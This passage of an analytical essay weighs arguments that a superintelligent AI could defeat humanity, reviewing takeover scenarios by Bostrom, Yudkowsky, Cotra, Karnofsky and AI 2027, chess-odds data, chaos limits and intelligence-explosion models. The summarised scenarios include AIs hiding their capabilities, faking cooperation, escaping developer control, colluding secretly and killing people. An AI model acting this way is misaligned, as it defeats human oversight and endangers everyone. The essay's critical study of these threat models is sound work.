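The takeover texts rarely omit a link. More often, they argue carefully that the capability will arrive and then say little about the means. All six give reasons for the capability, but only two give reasons for the means, and only one gives reasons for holding the result.

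Bostrom's scenario has four phases. People build an AI, the AI improves itself, it prepares in secret, and it acts openly once resistance would be useless. He lists "superpowers" that a superintelligence might have, such as hacking, social manipulation and technological research. The list explains what each skill would make possible, but the argument depends mostly on the claim that the AI would have enough of each one. His argument about concealment is stronger, because an AI that knew it was weak would have a clear reason to appear cooperative. He also argues that a patient singleton with fairly modest technology could eventually settle much of the universe, provided it had no intelligent opponents. But the difficult part is keeping opponents from appearing, which the singleton would have to do to hold its position, and this argument assumes it has succeeded.

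*AGI Ruin* covers the physical steps in a few sentences. Yudkowsky supports his claim about capability with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself. In his scenario, an AI uses the internet and an unwitting human helper to obtain a first, tiny factory, which leads to machines that kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what a powerful intelligence could do, so he could be right even if this particular plan would fail. But a lower bound also needs support, and he gives little reason to think that the factory would work or that nobody would notice. Once everyone was dead, the AI would need its own electricity and repairs, and he asserts that it could become independent of human infrastructure.

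Cotra is much more specific about how the AI comes to exist and why people trust it. A company trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of tasks, using human feedback. Alex learns to behave well while people can correct it, because that earns it the best scores. The company then deploys many copies to do scientific research, so Alex gets access without having to break in. The project continues despite warnings because companies are competing and take only basic safety measures. But Cotra gives few details of how the copies would defeat governments once humans start to lose control. She relies on the copies' very fast research to give them the means.

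Karnofsky bases his argument on the number of AIs, which he assumes are at human level. He argues that the computers needed to train the first such system could then run hundreds of millions of copies of it. The copies could earn money, recruit people and set up a headquarters that the authorities would struggle to detect because the property officially belonged to a human. Karnofsky then lists what the AIs might do from there, including weapons research and building robots, but doesn't estimate how long any of it would take. Whether these steps would work depends on the bottlenecks between thinking of them and carrying them out.

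In the version of *AI 2027* that ends in disaster, AIs take over more and more of the research at a leading American company. Their developers find signs that the latest system is misaligned, but the people in charge continue because China is close behind. The government then helps the AIs build a robot economy, whose growth *AI 2027* compares with the conversion of American factories in the Second World War. The AIs kill humanity only when they have enough robots to do without it. The scenario also covers a rival, a Chinese system that secretly reaches an agreement with the American one. No other text in the table explains so fully who would keep the power stations running, but *AI 2027* also gives readers more to dispute, including every date and growth rate.

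Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle of their book to a story about an AI called Sable. It leaves its company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and hides. It then causes a pandemic, and the survivors need AI and robots to replace lost workers. The story therefore describes how an AI could obtain physical means with people's help, which *AGI Ruin* doesn't do. The last steps still depend on technology that they don't describe in a way anyone could check. They present the story as one example of how an AI could win, and they think we can predict that it would win without knowing how.

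The two sceptics also leave gaps. Booch adds that an AI would have to compete with human economies for resources, but he doesn't consider that people might not want to unplug an AI their businesses depend on. Pinker does address capability, pointing out that intelligence can't produce knowledge without testing ideas against the world, and that engineers improve and test technology step by step. But his AI stays a "brain in a vat" only if people refuse to cooperate with it, and he gives no reason to think they would. By late 2026, more than a billion people were using AI, and many companies had connected it to their software.

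*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs three popular sceptical arguments and reports that academic writers had given them little or no attention. One is that people would have many opportunities to intervene before a catastrophe. Assessing that argument requires identifying the opportunities and who could use them, so sceptics need to describe a path to catastrophe as much as pessimists do.

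### Critics who take the risk seriously

Some complaints about vague arguments come from people who think AI could be catastrophic. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticises the claim that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He calls the case for it "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" with many hidden assumptions. One is that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers find that models have a much more complicated psychology. He still regards misalignment as a real danger, because AI systems develop strange behaviour for many reasons and some of it could be destructive.

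This criticism targets the second premise of the basic argument, about what an AI would want. Amodei is much briefer about the third, that a sufficiently capable AI would win. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". His reasons are that it could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, speed up the development of new robots, and direct people who had never met it. He compares the danger to earlier fears about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, but both countries began with armies and territory, and neither took over the world.

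Amodei also writes that "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens". He follows this with examples of motives an AI might acquire, such as concluding that it is in a video game and must defeat the other players. Not relying on one story about motives is reasonable when many are possible. The same reasoning would apply to ways of winning only if there were many of those too, and a single obstacle, such as a shortage of robots, could block several at once.

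The word "power" can make the same gap hard to notice. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), few arguments that AIs will seek power discuss at length what power means. In a leading theorem on the subject, power means an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. An AI could seek power in this sense because it wanted to help people. Even if its goals were harmful, showing that it would prefer more options wouldn't show that it could get them against opposition.

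Specialists have found gaps in their own field's work. In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reviewed ten accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe. They wrote that one of Christiano's scenarios was too vague about which systems people would automate, making it hard to judge how likely failures were to spread. They also asked why governments wouldn't keep military decisions in human hands. Most of the other weaknesses they listed concern how developers would build an AI and how it would acquire bad goals. This focus suited their aim of finding useful alignment research, but it meant they examined the later steps towards catastrophe less closely.

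One paper in the review, by Michael Cohen and colleagues, lists the disputed premise among its assumptions. They assume that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game "if winning is possible". That condition matters because the later links have to establish whether an AI could win against humanity. The reviewers thought the paper's arguments for a catastrophic result were brief, but Cohen and colleagues state the assumption openly, so a reader can at least reject it.

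The philosopher Joe Carlsmith went further in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the DeepMind researchers also reviewed. He divided the argument into six claims, one of which is that AIs' attempts to gain power would grow until they permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. He gave this claim a 40% probability if the earlier claims were true. Although his report is explicit about the contest between AIs and humanity, the reviewers complained that it didn't explain how people would come to build such AIs.

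In his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah, who works at DeepMind, asks for an account of how people will develop AGI and an account of how that AGI would cause a catastrophe. He says both must refer to the same kind of AGI. Otherwise an author could predict an AI that does most office work, then describe what a vastly stronger one could do. Shah thought there were not yet any compelling examples of these accounts. The slides are undated, and *AI 2027* was partly an attempt to provide such an example.

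Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a stricter standard. They reject the direct inference from advanced intelligence to human extinction and ask for a separate argument for each step between them. Extinction requires more steps than a takeover, because people live in many places and some might survive and adapt even after an enormous disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction must therefore explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

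Sienicki and Sienicki also address a practical reason for leaving the path out, which is that a detailed account of how to cause a catastrophe might help someone cause one. They describe the conditions that would have to hold and the safeguards that would have to fail, but give no methods. A writer can explain that an AI would need control of factories, and why its owners might give it that control, without explaining how to seize a factory.

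## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People who don't explain how a superintelligence would win sometimes reply that nobody could. They say they can't predict what an AI far more intelligent than they are would do, but they can still predict who would win. The best support for this reply comes from chess.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so he would guess the same next move for both. But his belief still leads him to predict that Kasparov will win, and that prediction could turn out false. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city can be confident that a friend will get her to the airport without knowing which turns he will take.

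Yudkowsky has also imagined a machine that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities he would give to each of Kasparov's possible moves. On every turn, he would be exactly as unsure about the machine's move as about Kasparov's, yet he would easily beat the machine and lose to Kasparov. A person can therefore be unsure of the moves and still be sure of the result. Anyone who could predict Kasparov's every move would play at least as well as Kasparov by making the predicted moves. Similarly, perhaps only a superintelligence could provide the exact plan that a superintelligence would follow.

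MIRI's August 2025 essay *The Problem* applies this to AI. It describes how Stockfish, the leading chess program, changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them, and predicts that a superintelligence will be as ruthlessly effective in the real world. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI adds that a cleverer opponent is even harder to outmanoeuvre in real life than in chess, because there are many more possible moves.

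This is a good answer to anyone who demands every step in advance. But the visitor in the car knows something about the path. As Yudkowsky says, she must believe that her friend wants to get her there, plans well enough and knows the city. She also assumes that he has a car and that the roads are open. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence would win needs similar background knowledge. In chess, most of that knowledge comes from the rules.

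### What a chess rating measures

The Elo system turns a difference in ratings into a prediction. If one player is rated D points above another,

stronger player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. This is the simple contest formula with equal effort on both sides and r = 10^(D/400), where D is the lead in points, so a lead of 800 gives r = 100.

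In a war between people and an AI, r is a guess. In chess it comes from the results of many games, and it is reliable because five conditions hold:

- The ratings come from the same game that the players are about to play.
- Both sides start with equal forces.
- Both can see the whole board.
- Practice costs almost nothing.
- The rules don't change.

None of these clearly holds in a conflict over control of the world. That doesn't show that the AI would lose, since some of the differences could help it.

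### Playing without a queen

Chess players have long tested the second condition by giving odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this against Stockfish 14. titotal's rating was about 1,100 and the program's was an estimated 3,549, which gave titotal a nominal chance of about one in 1.3 million of winning a normal game. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When it started without two bishops, they were about even. When it was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and played some 30 more before winning one.

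At queen odds, the weaker player's method was to exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, the weaker player starts with 39 points of pieces to the program's 30. After both sides have traded off their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, and the weaker player's advantage has grown from 30% to 50%. The program also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared people fighting an AGI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight didn't matter. titotal replied that by the same reasoning, the chess engine Stockfish would be certain to win even without its queen, and it wasn't.

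However, Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent were as good as itself, which is a poor way to catch a weaker player who is far ahead. Several people outside the team behind another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since adapted versions of it for odds games. These versions complicate the position and avoid exchanges because, as the grandmaster Larry Kaufman explains, being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports a match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) gives the results of three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games at rook odds against 17 players, from club level to international master. Leela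 Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest in which the program gave up its queen in return for a knight.

| Program starts without | Opponent | Speed of play | Program's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes each | 83% |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes each) | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 68% |
| Rook | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes each | 71% |
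| Queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Blitz | 41% |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (a minute or two each) | 50% |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight contest. Several other grandmasters tried and failed.

These results support both sides of the argument. Skill can make up for a large shortage of resources, and by more than most players expected. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that in blitz, a person needs to be close to international master strength to break even against the version that starts without a queen. An extra queen was enough for titotal against Stockfish, but it would probably not be enough against Leela. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs a large number of these games, compares losing to Leela to playing while tired and making one blunder after another, rather than to facing a genius.

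But resources can also cancel a large advantage in skill. Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even against Leela in slow games at rook odds. If Leela is roughly as strong in normal games as titotal's Stockfish, the Elo formula gives it an advantage of about 750 to 1 over that player, and giving up one rook reduces this to 1 to 1.

How far skill can make up for a missing piece also depends on the kind of skill. Komodo Dragon, an older program, was far stronger than any human in normal games, but in three matches against grandmasters at knight odds, it won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. Leela won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 against Lenderman. Leela did better largely because it had been trained for the handicap, so a program's rating in equal games was a poor guide to its results with a handicap.

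Thinking time matters too. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated about 2,900 in blitz but only about 2,300 when its opponents had 90 minutes each. Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases, so the people gained about 600 points from having longer to think. They still had to play very well to win, and nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy score below 97%.

It is hard to say what the equivalent of a queen would be in a conflict with an AI. titotal doesn't think 30% more people would be enough, because generals have won battles against much worse odds. But an AI that people discovered early might face all the world's armies while still relying on people for its electricity and computers.

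MIRI replies that a superintelligence would hide what it could do until it was able to strike decisively. If the AI chooses when the conflict starts, it can wait until it has the resources it lacks, and people may even give them to it. In a discussion of the limits of intelligence, a reader compared humanity's resources to extra stones in the game of Go, and someone answered that people are trying to give AIs as many stones as they can. These replies are reasonable, but they are claims about access and detection. The size of the capability gap doesn't establish them, so they need evidence about companies, governments and security.

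### The other four conditions

Chess ratings predict the results of chess games, but not poker games. To predict who would win a conflict over control of the world, MIRI relies on a broader pattern, which is that soon after AI can do something at all, it usually does it much better than any person. MIRI expects the same in science and engineering, and by late 2026 it has happened in a good deal of mathematics. But mathematics and board games have quick, cheap and clear tests of success. Seizing power has none of these, so the pattern may not extend to it.

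Practice is part of the reason. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, which it could do because losing had no consequences. The Leela odds programs had played more than a million games by December 2025. An AI can't attempt a million takeovers and learn from the failures. It could practise parts of the task, such as persuasion or programming, and use simulations, but a simulation of how governments respond to an AI would be only as accurate as its assumptions.

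Hidden information could help either side. titotal thinks that secrets, betrayal and new technology generally favour the more intelligent party, and an AI could use all three. But people can also keep secrets from an AI, including traps and tests that it doesn't recognise.

The lack of fixed rules can also help either side. Stockfish can't bribe its opponent or add a second queen, while a superintelligence might find moves like these that nobody had considered. But an amateur free to break the rules could beat Stockfish by turning off the computer. When anything is allowed, the result depends partly on who can reach the switch, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

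### How errors grow

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses a simplified pinball table to show that even a perfect planner can't foresee everything. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The ball bounces among the disks without friction, and the player tries to keep it there for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball is off course by a tiny distance e. It then meets the curved edge of the disk at an angle that is wrong by at least e/R. The bounce doubles that error, and by the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next disk, it is off course by at least 2Le/R. With these measurements, the error grows at least fivefold at each bounce:

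error after N bounces ≥ 5^N × initial error

If the first error is the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, it grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. A ball meant to hit the centre of the next disk could then miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out aiming much more precisely than an atom's width, so nobody can plan the path beyond about 12 bounces, however intelligent they are.

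Extra precision also helps very little. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would manage about three bounces. Making it a million times as accurate would add fewer than nine.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaotic systems set an upper limit on some abilities. Their best-known example is the weather, which they say is unpredictable after about ten days. They accept that a superintelligence could still predict averages and other statistics, and might find patterns that people have missed. They also suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely over a long period.

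Limits like this can turn out to be higher than people thought. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to search for small corrections to the recorded starting conditions that would have produced better forecasts. The best corrections kept forecasts useful for up to 27.5 days, about twice the supposed limit. But finding them required knowing the weather that followed, so nobody could have made those forecasts at the time. The same starting conditions helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less, which suggests that some corrections merely compensated for GraphCast's own errors. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) tries to separate errors in the starting conditions from errors in the model, though only for large weather systems.

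A more damaging reply is that players don't need to predict what they can control. Heninger himself notes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim for safe ramps, avoiding the disks where its motion is chaotic. In a comment on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, one critic points out that engineers can contain the chaotic plasma in a fusion reactor by correcting it very quickly, without predicting it far ahead. Someone who badly wanted a high score could also open the machine and change the number on the display. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also rule out human success, yet people carry out ambitious plans in the same unpredictable world. The question is therefore how much exploitable order they have missed.

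These replies defeat the idea that chaos would make a superintelligence harmless. They don't make its victory as certain as it would be in chess, because controlling events requires the means to intervene in them. The critic notes that speed, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. An AI that already ran factories and armies could correct its mistakes as they happened, while one still hiding on its developers' computers would have few ways to intervene and would depend much more on foresight. Chaos is therefore a greater obstacle at the beginning of a takeover than at the end.

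### Long plans and forecasting contests

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to surpass people at tasks with short horizons and clear feedback. Over longer periods, they argue, unpredictable events matter more and additional intelligence helps less. An AI with long-term goals would also face people who had their own AI tools for short-term work, so people would need to match it only at long-term strategy, where its advantage would be smallest. Barak and Edelman present these claims as more likely true than false.

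The argument is strongest for plans that nobody can revise. If the planner can adjust after each of many steps, a longer contest can favour the more skilful side. Suppose one side gains an average of 0.1 points on each step, while luck moves the score by about one point either way. That side is ahead about 54% of the time after one step, 84% after 100 independent steps and about 98% after 400. Casinos make money from small advantages in the same way. But in a takeover, one bad early step could lead to discovery and end the contest.

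Forecasting contests offer some evidence about judgement in noisy situations, and AI has improved at them much faster than Barak and Edelman's argument might suggest. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the spring of 2025.

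It is no longer safe to assume that people have better judgement than AI systems about messy events. But a tie with the best human team is very different from an 800-point lead in chess. If AI systems stay only slightly above human level in the next few rounds, that would suggest there is little room to improve on human forecasting. If they pull far ahead, Barak and Edelman's argument will be much weaker. Even then, these questions cover only a few months, and forecasters don't have to make anything happen while opponents try to stop them.

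### Animals and conquistadors

Many people offer a historical comparison instead of describing how a superintelligence would win. The most common one is that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI would dominate humans. Gorillas now survive only where people let them, and they could not have predicted rifles or logging roads.

This comparison shows that intelligence can eventually lead to overwhelming power. But modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years and were fairly uncommon for most of that time. Their power grew enormously after they began farming, without any comparable change in their brains. It came from larger populations, and from tools and knowledge passed down over many generations. An AI would start with much of that knowledge and could copy itself, so it might need far less time. The animals also never noticed a contest,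 and they didn't build the humans, run their power supply or have any way to switch them off.

MIRI compares a superintelligence fighting humanity to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. At a minimum, it pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, so they do about 200 years of thinking every week. But a modern army arrives with its weapons already built. Modern engineers stranded in the eleventh century would know far more than anyone around them but would still need metal, workers and a patron. MIRI accepts that thinking 10,000 times as fast doesn't mean developing technology 10,000 times as fast, because tests take time. It expects a superintelligence to need fewer tests and to work with very small machines, which can run experiments faster. That would speed up development, though MIRI doesn't say by how much.

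In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo chose closer precedents: Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who each won control over large regions with small forces in the early sixteenth century. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Kokotajlo argued that their technology and experience gave them an advantage over their opponents, though they were far from superintelligent. A modest advantage may therefore be enough for a small group to defeat a large society.

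Critics point to disease, allies and weapons. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege. An epidemic had probably killed an earlier Inca emperor, and his sons then fought a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived. Cortés suffered heavy losses when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, and he returned with tens of thousands of indigenous allies who had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs. The Spaniards also had steel, horses, guns and ships that could bring reinforcements.

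Kokotajlo uses Albuquerque to answer the objection about disease, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same illnesses as Europeans. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. But he mostly captured ports and sea routes, with the help of well-armed ships, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

The historical examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men who had much the same advantages as Cortés's soldiers, and only four of them survived.

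The Spaniards' allies are the most relevant part of the comparison. They weaken the claim that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire, but they also show how a small group can obtain an army by exploiting divisions among its opponents. An AI might do the same with rival companies or countries. Unlike the claim that the conquistadors were more capable, this describes part of a path and suggests something to look for.

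### Unknown paths and lower bounds

People who can't describe the path have two replies left. One is that there may be many paths. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare several takeover attempts at once and would need only one to succeed. People could think of a hundred paths and block them all without finding the one it would use, so a list of failed scenarios is weak evidence of safety. But the same shortage could defeat many of the attempts, and one failed attempt could alert people to the rest.

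The other reply, from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, is that a published scenario is only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In chess, if an amateur can find a forced win, a stronger player can too. But if the amateur's line is flawed, it establishes no lower bound. MIRI's nation of fast scientists is a lower bound on how well the AI could think, not on its chance of winning.

So an argument can show which side is more likely to win without describing how. Other things being equal, a more capable opponent has better odds, and past a certain point it will probably win in ways that nobody listed. That is enough to justify taking the danger seriously and giving it a probability well above zero. It might also justify delaying superintelligence, since a government can have reason to avoid a contest without knowing how it would lose.

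The argument can't support near-certainty by itself, and a wider capability gap doesn't help much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a conflict with an AI would be enough like chess for an 800-point rating lead to give the AI a 99% chance of winning. If it isn't like chess, she gives the AI a 30% chance. Her overall estimate is then about 64.5%. Doubling the lead to 1,600 points raises the 99% to 99.99% but adds only half a percentage point to the total. To change her estimate much, she would need evidence about whether the conflict would be like chess, which means evidence about resources, detection and the time needed to act. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene, and they would need this kind of evidence as well as the comparison with Stockfish to support such a high estimate.

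The argument also can't provide a date or a mechanism. Someone sure that Kasparov will win still can't say whether he will do it in 20 moves or 60, or which piece will give checkmate. That hardly matters to the loser in chess, but a government that has to choose between guarding data centres, monitoring laboratories and keeping power stations independent of AI needs to know which of these defences an AI would have to get past, and how soon.

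## How an AI would gain the capability

How soon an AI could win such a contest depends first on how quickly it could become far more capable than people. Most explanations rely on the feedback loop that I. J. Good described in 1965, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Researchers have since turned it into a model in which whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on one number.

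### The loop and the number r

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden set out the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They hold the number of computers fixed and assume that AI does all AI research. Better software then has the same effect as a larger research staff, because the same computers can run more AI researchers or better ones, and those researchers improve the software further.

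The number r is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. (It is unrelated to the r in the contest model, which stood for effectiveness in a fight.) Quality here means efficiency, so software of twice the quality gets twice as much AI work out of the same computers.

If r is 1.2, software quality doubles each time total effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers are twice as productive after each doubling, so the next one takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

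| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The starting speed also matters, because a loop that slows down can still cause a lot of trouble early on. If AI researchers achieved the first doubling in one month instead of six, even the r = 0.7 case would bring five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, in about ten months.

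Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. Allowing for uncertainty about the starting speed and the physical limits of software, they estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Their range for r includes both of the cases above, so it doesn't show whether progress would accelerate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Researchers have had to infer r from rough measures, such as the number of people working on AI and the efficiency of past algorithms.

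*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two more loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, it helps to produce more of them. Both could continue after software improvements ran out, but they depend on factories.

### Whether AI researchers would run out of computers

An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to test it by training a model. If the supply of computers is fixed, a laboratory with a million AI researchers may be able to test hardly any more ideas than before, even if it produces as many as a million people would. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to a runaway loop.

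The argument's strength depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Let C be computing power for experiments and L be research labour, both starting at 1.

| How well labour replaces computing power | Research effort | Effort if labour grows 10-fold | Effort if labour grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | (C + L)/2 | 5.5 | 500.5 |
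| Partly | √(C × L) | 3.2 | 32 |
| Poorly | 2/(1/C + 1/L) | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In the bottom row, no number of AI researchers can more than double the pace. Even in the middle row, progress slows instead of accelerating at r = 1.2. Doubling labour raises research effort by a factor of only 1.41, so each doubling of software takes 1.78/1.41, or 1.26, times as long as the last. Progress would accelerate only if r were greater than 2.

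Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing power and labour can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one of the two models they fitted, each can replace the other, which favours an explosion. In the second, which allows for the possibility that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest AI models, each is of little use without the other. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what a researcher assumes about experiments.

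A common reply to the pessimistic version is that computing power for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while research labour has grown perhaps a few thousand-fold. If each were nearly useless without the other, laboratories would have wasted most of those computers, and they don't appear to have done so. But this is evidence about adding computers to a limited number of researchers, whereas the loop would add research labour while computers stayed limited.

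*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* traces much of the disagreement to how far automated research could get on a fixed supply of computers, which nobody can measure yet. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have very different intuitions about this from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad questioned the premise of accelerating growth more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). That hypothesis requires fast growth to last until AI is far more intelligent than humans. Thorstad thinks that such a strong claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders haven't supplied it. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

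One is that good ideas get harder to find. By the 2010s, keeping up the usual doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This effect is real, but r already includes it. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times in the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors, which is an r of roughly 5. Software may do worse than chips, so the example doesn't establish that an explosion would happen, but it shows that harder ideas alone needn't prevent one.

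Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, since the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed even when the other parts get faster. In AI research the slowest part is most likely to be the supply of computers for experiments, so this objection depends on the disputed question of whether more research effort can substitute for more computers.

Physical limits are harder to dispute but less useful for predicting where growth will stop. A chip can't have parts smaller than atoms, and energy costs money. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so today's data centres are far from the physical limit for general intelligence. Growth must stop somewhere, but nobody knows whether that point is slightly or far above human level.

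His last objection is that in chess and some other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that every 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. This is correct, but it also weakens their case, because if the shape of the curve depends on the choice of scale, nobody can infer from "a thousand times better software" how much more an AI could do.

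Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines (quoted in Luuk 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). Thorstad's objections are enough to show that "unquestionably" is too strong, but they don't make an explosion improbable, because the most plausible values of r lie on both sides of the threshold.

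### What intelligence can't speed up

AI researchers can at least test most of their ideas on computers. A superintelligence would also have to surpass people in sciences where a test means growing cells or waiting for patients to recover. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help in such fields and lists five things that limit it:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and machines take time to respond.
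- Some fields lack data. Brilliant particle physicists can't choose between theories if no accelerator has produced the relevant measurements.
- Some systems are chaotic or too complex to predict.
- People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and habits.
- Physical laws rule some things out.

Amodei still expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He thinks AI will gradually get around most of the limits, for example by inventing faster experiments, though it can't change the laws of physics. Even this optimistic forecast is for a speedup far smaller than an AI's advantage in thinking speed.

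Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which intelligence helps a scientist choose which idea to test but doesn't shorten the test. Suppose one idea in ten works. An ordinary scientist who spots the best idea 10% of the time, and otherwise guesses, succeeds 19% of the time, while a perfect chooser succeeds every time and is therefore about five times as fast. If working ideas were extremely rare, this advantage would approach but never exceed tenfold. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser needed 9.4 units of time to make every discovery in a digital field and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long.

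The ceiling of ten comes from the assumption that the ordinary scientist spots the best idea a tenth of the time. If the figure were one in a thousand, the ceiling would be a thousand. The model also leaves out ways a better scientist might avoid slow tests, such as getting more from old data. Luuk accepts that fields that exist entirely on computers avoid most of these delays. An AI might therefore advance quickly in programming and mathematics but much more slowly in biology or materials, which would give it a large capability gap in some fields but not in all.

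### How much of the research AI can do

By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about the loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides it into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Most of the tests concern the first stage.

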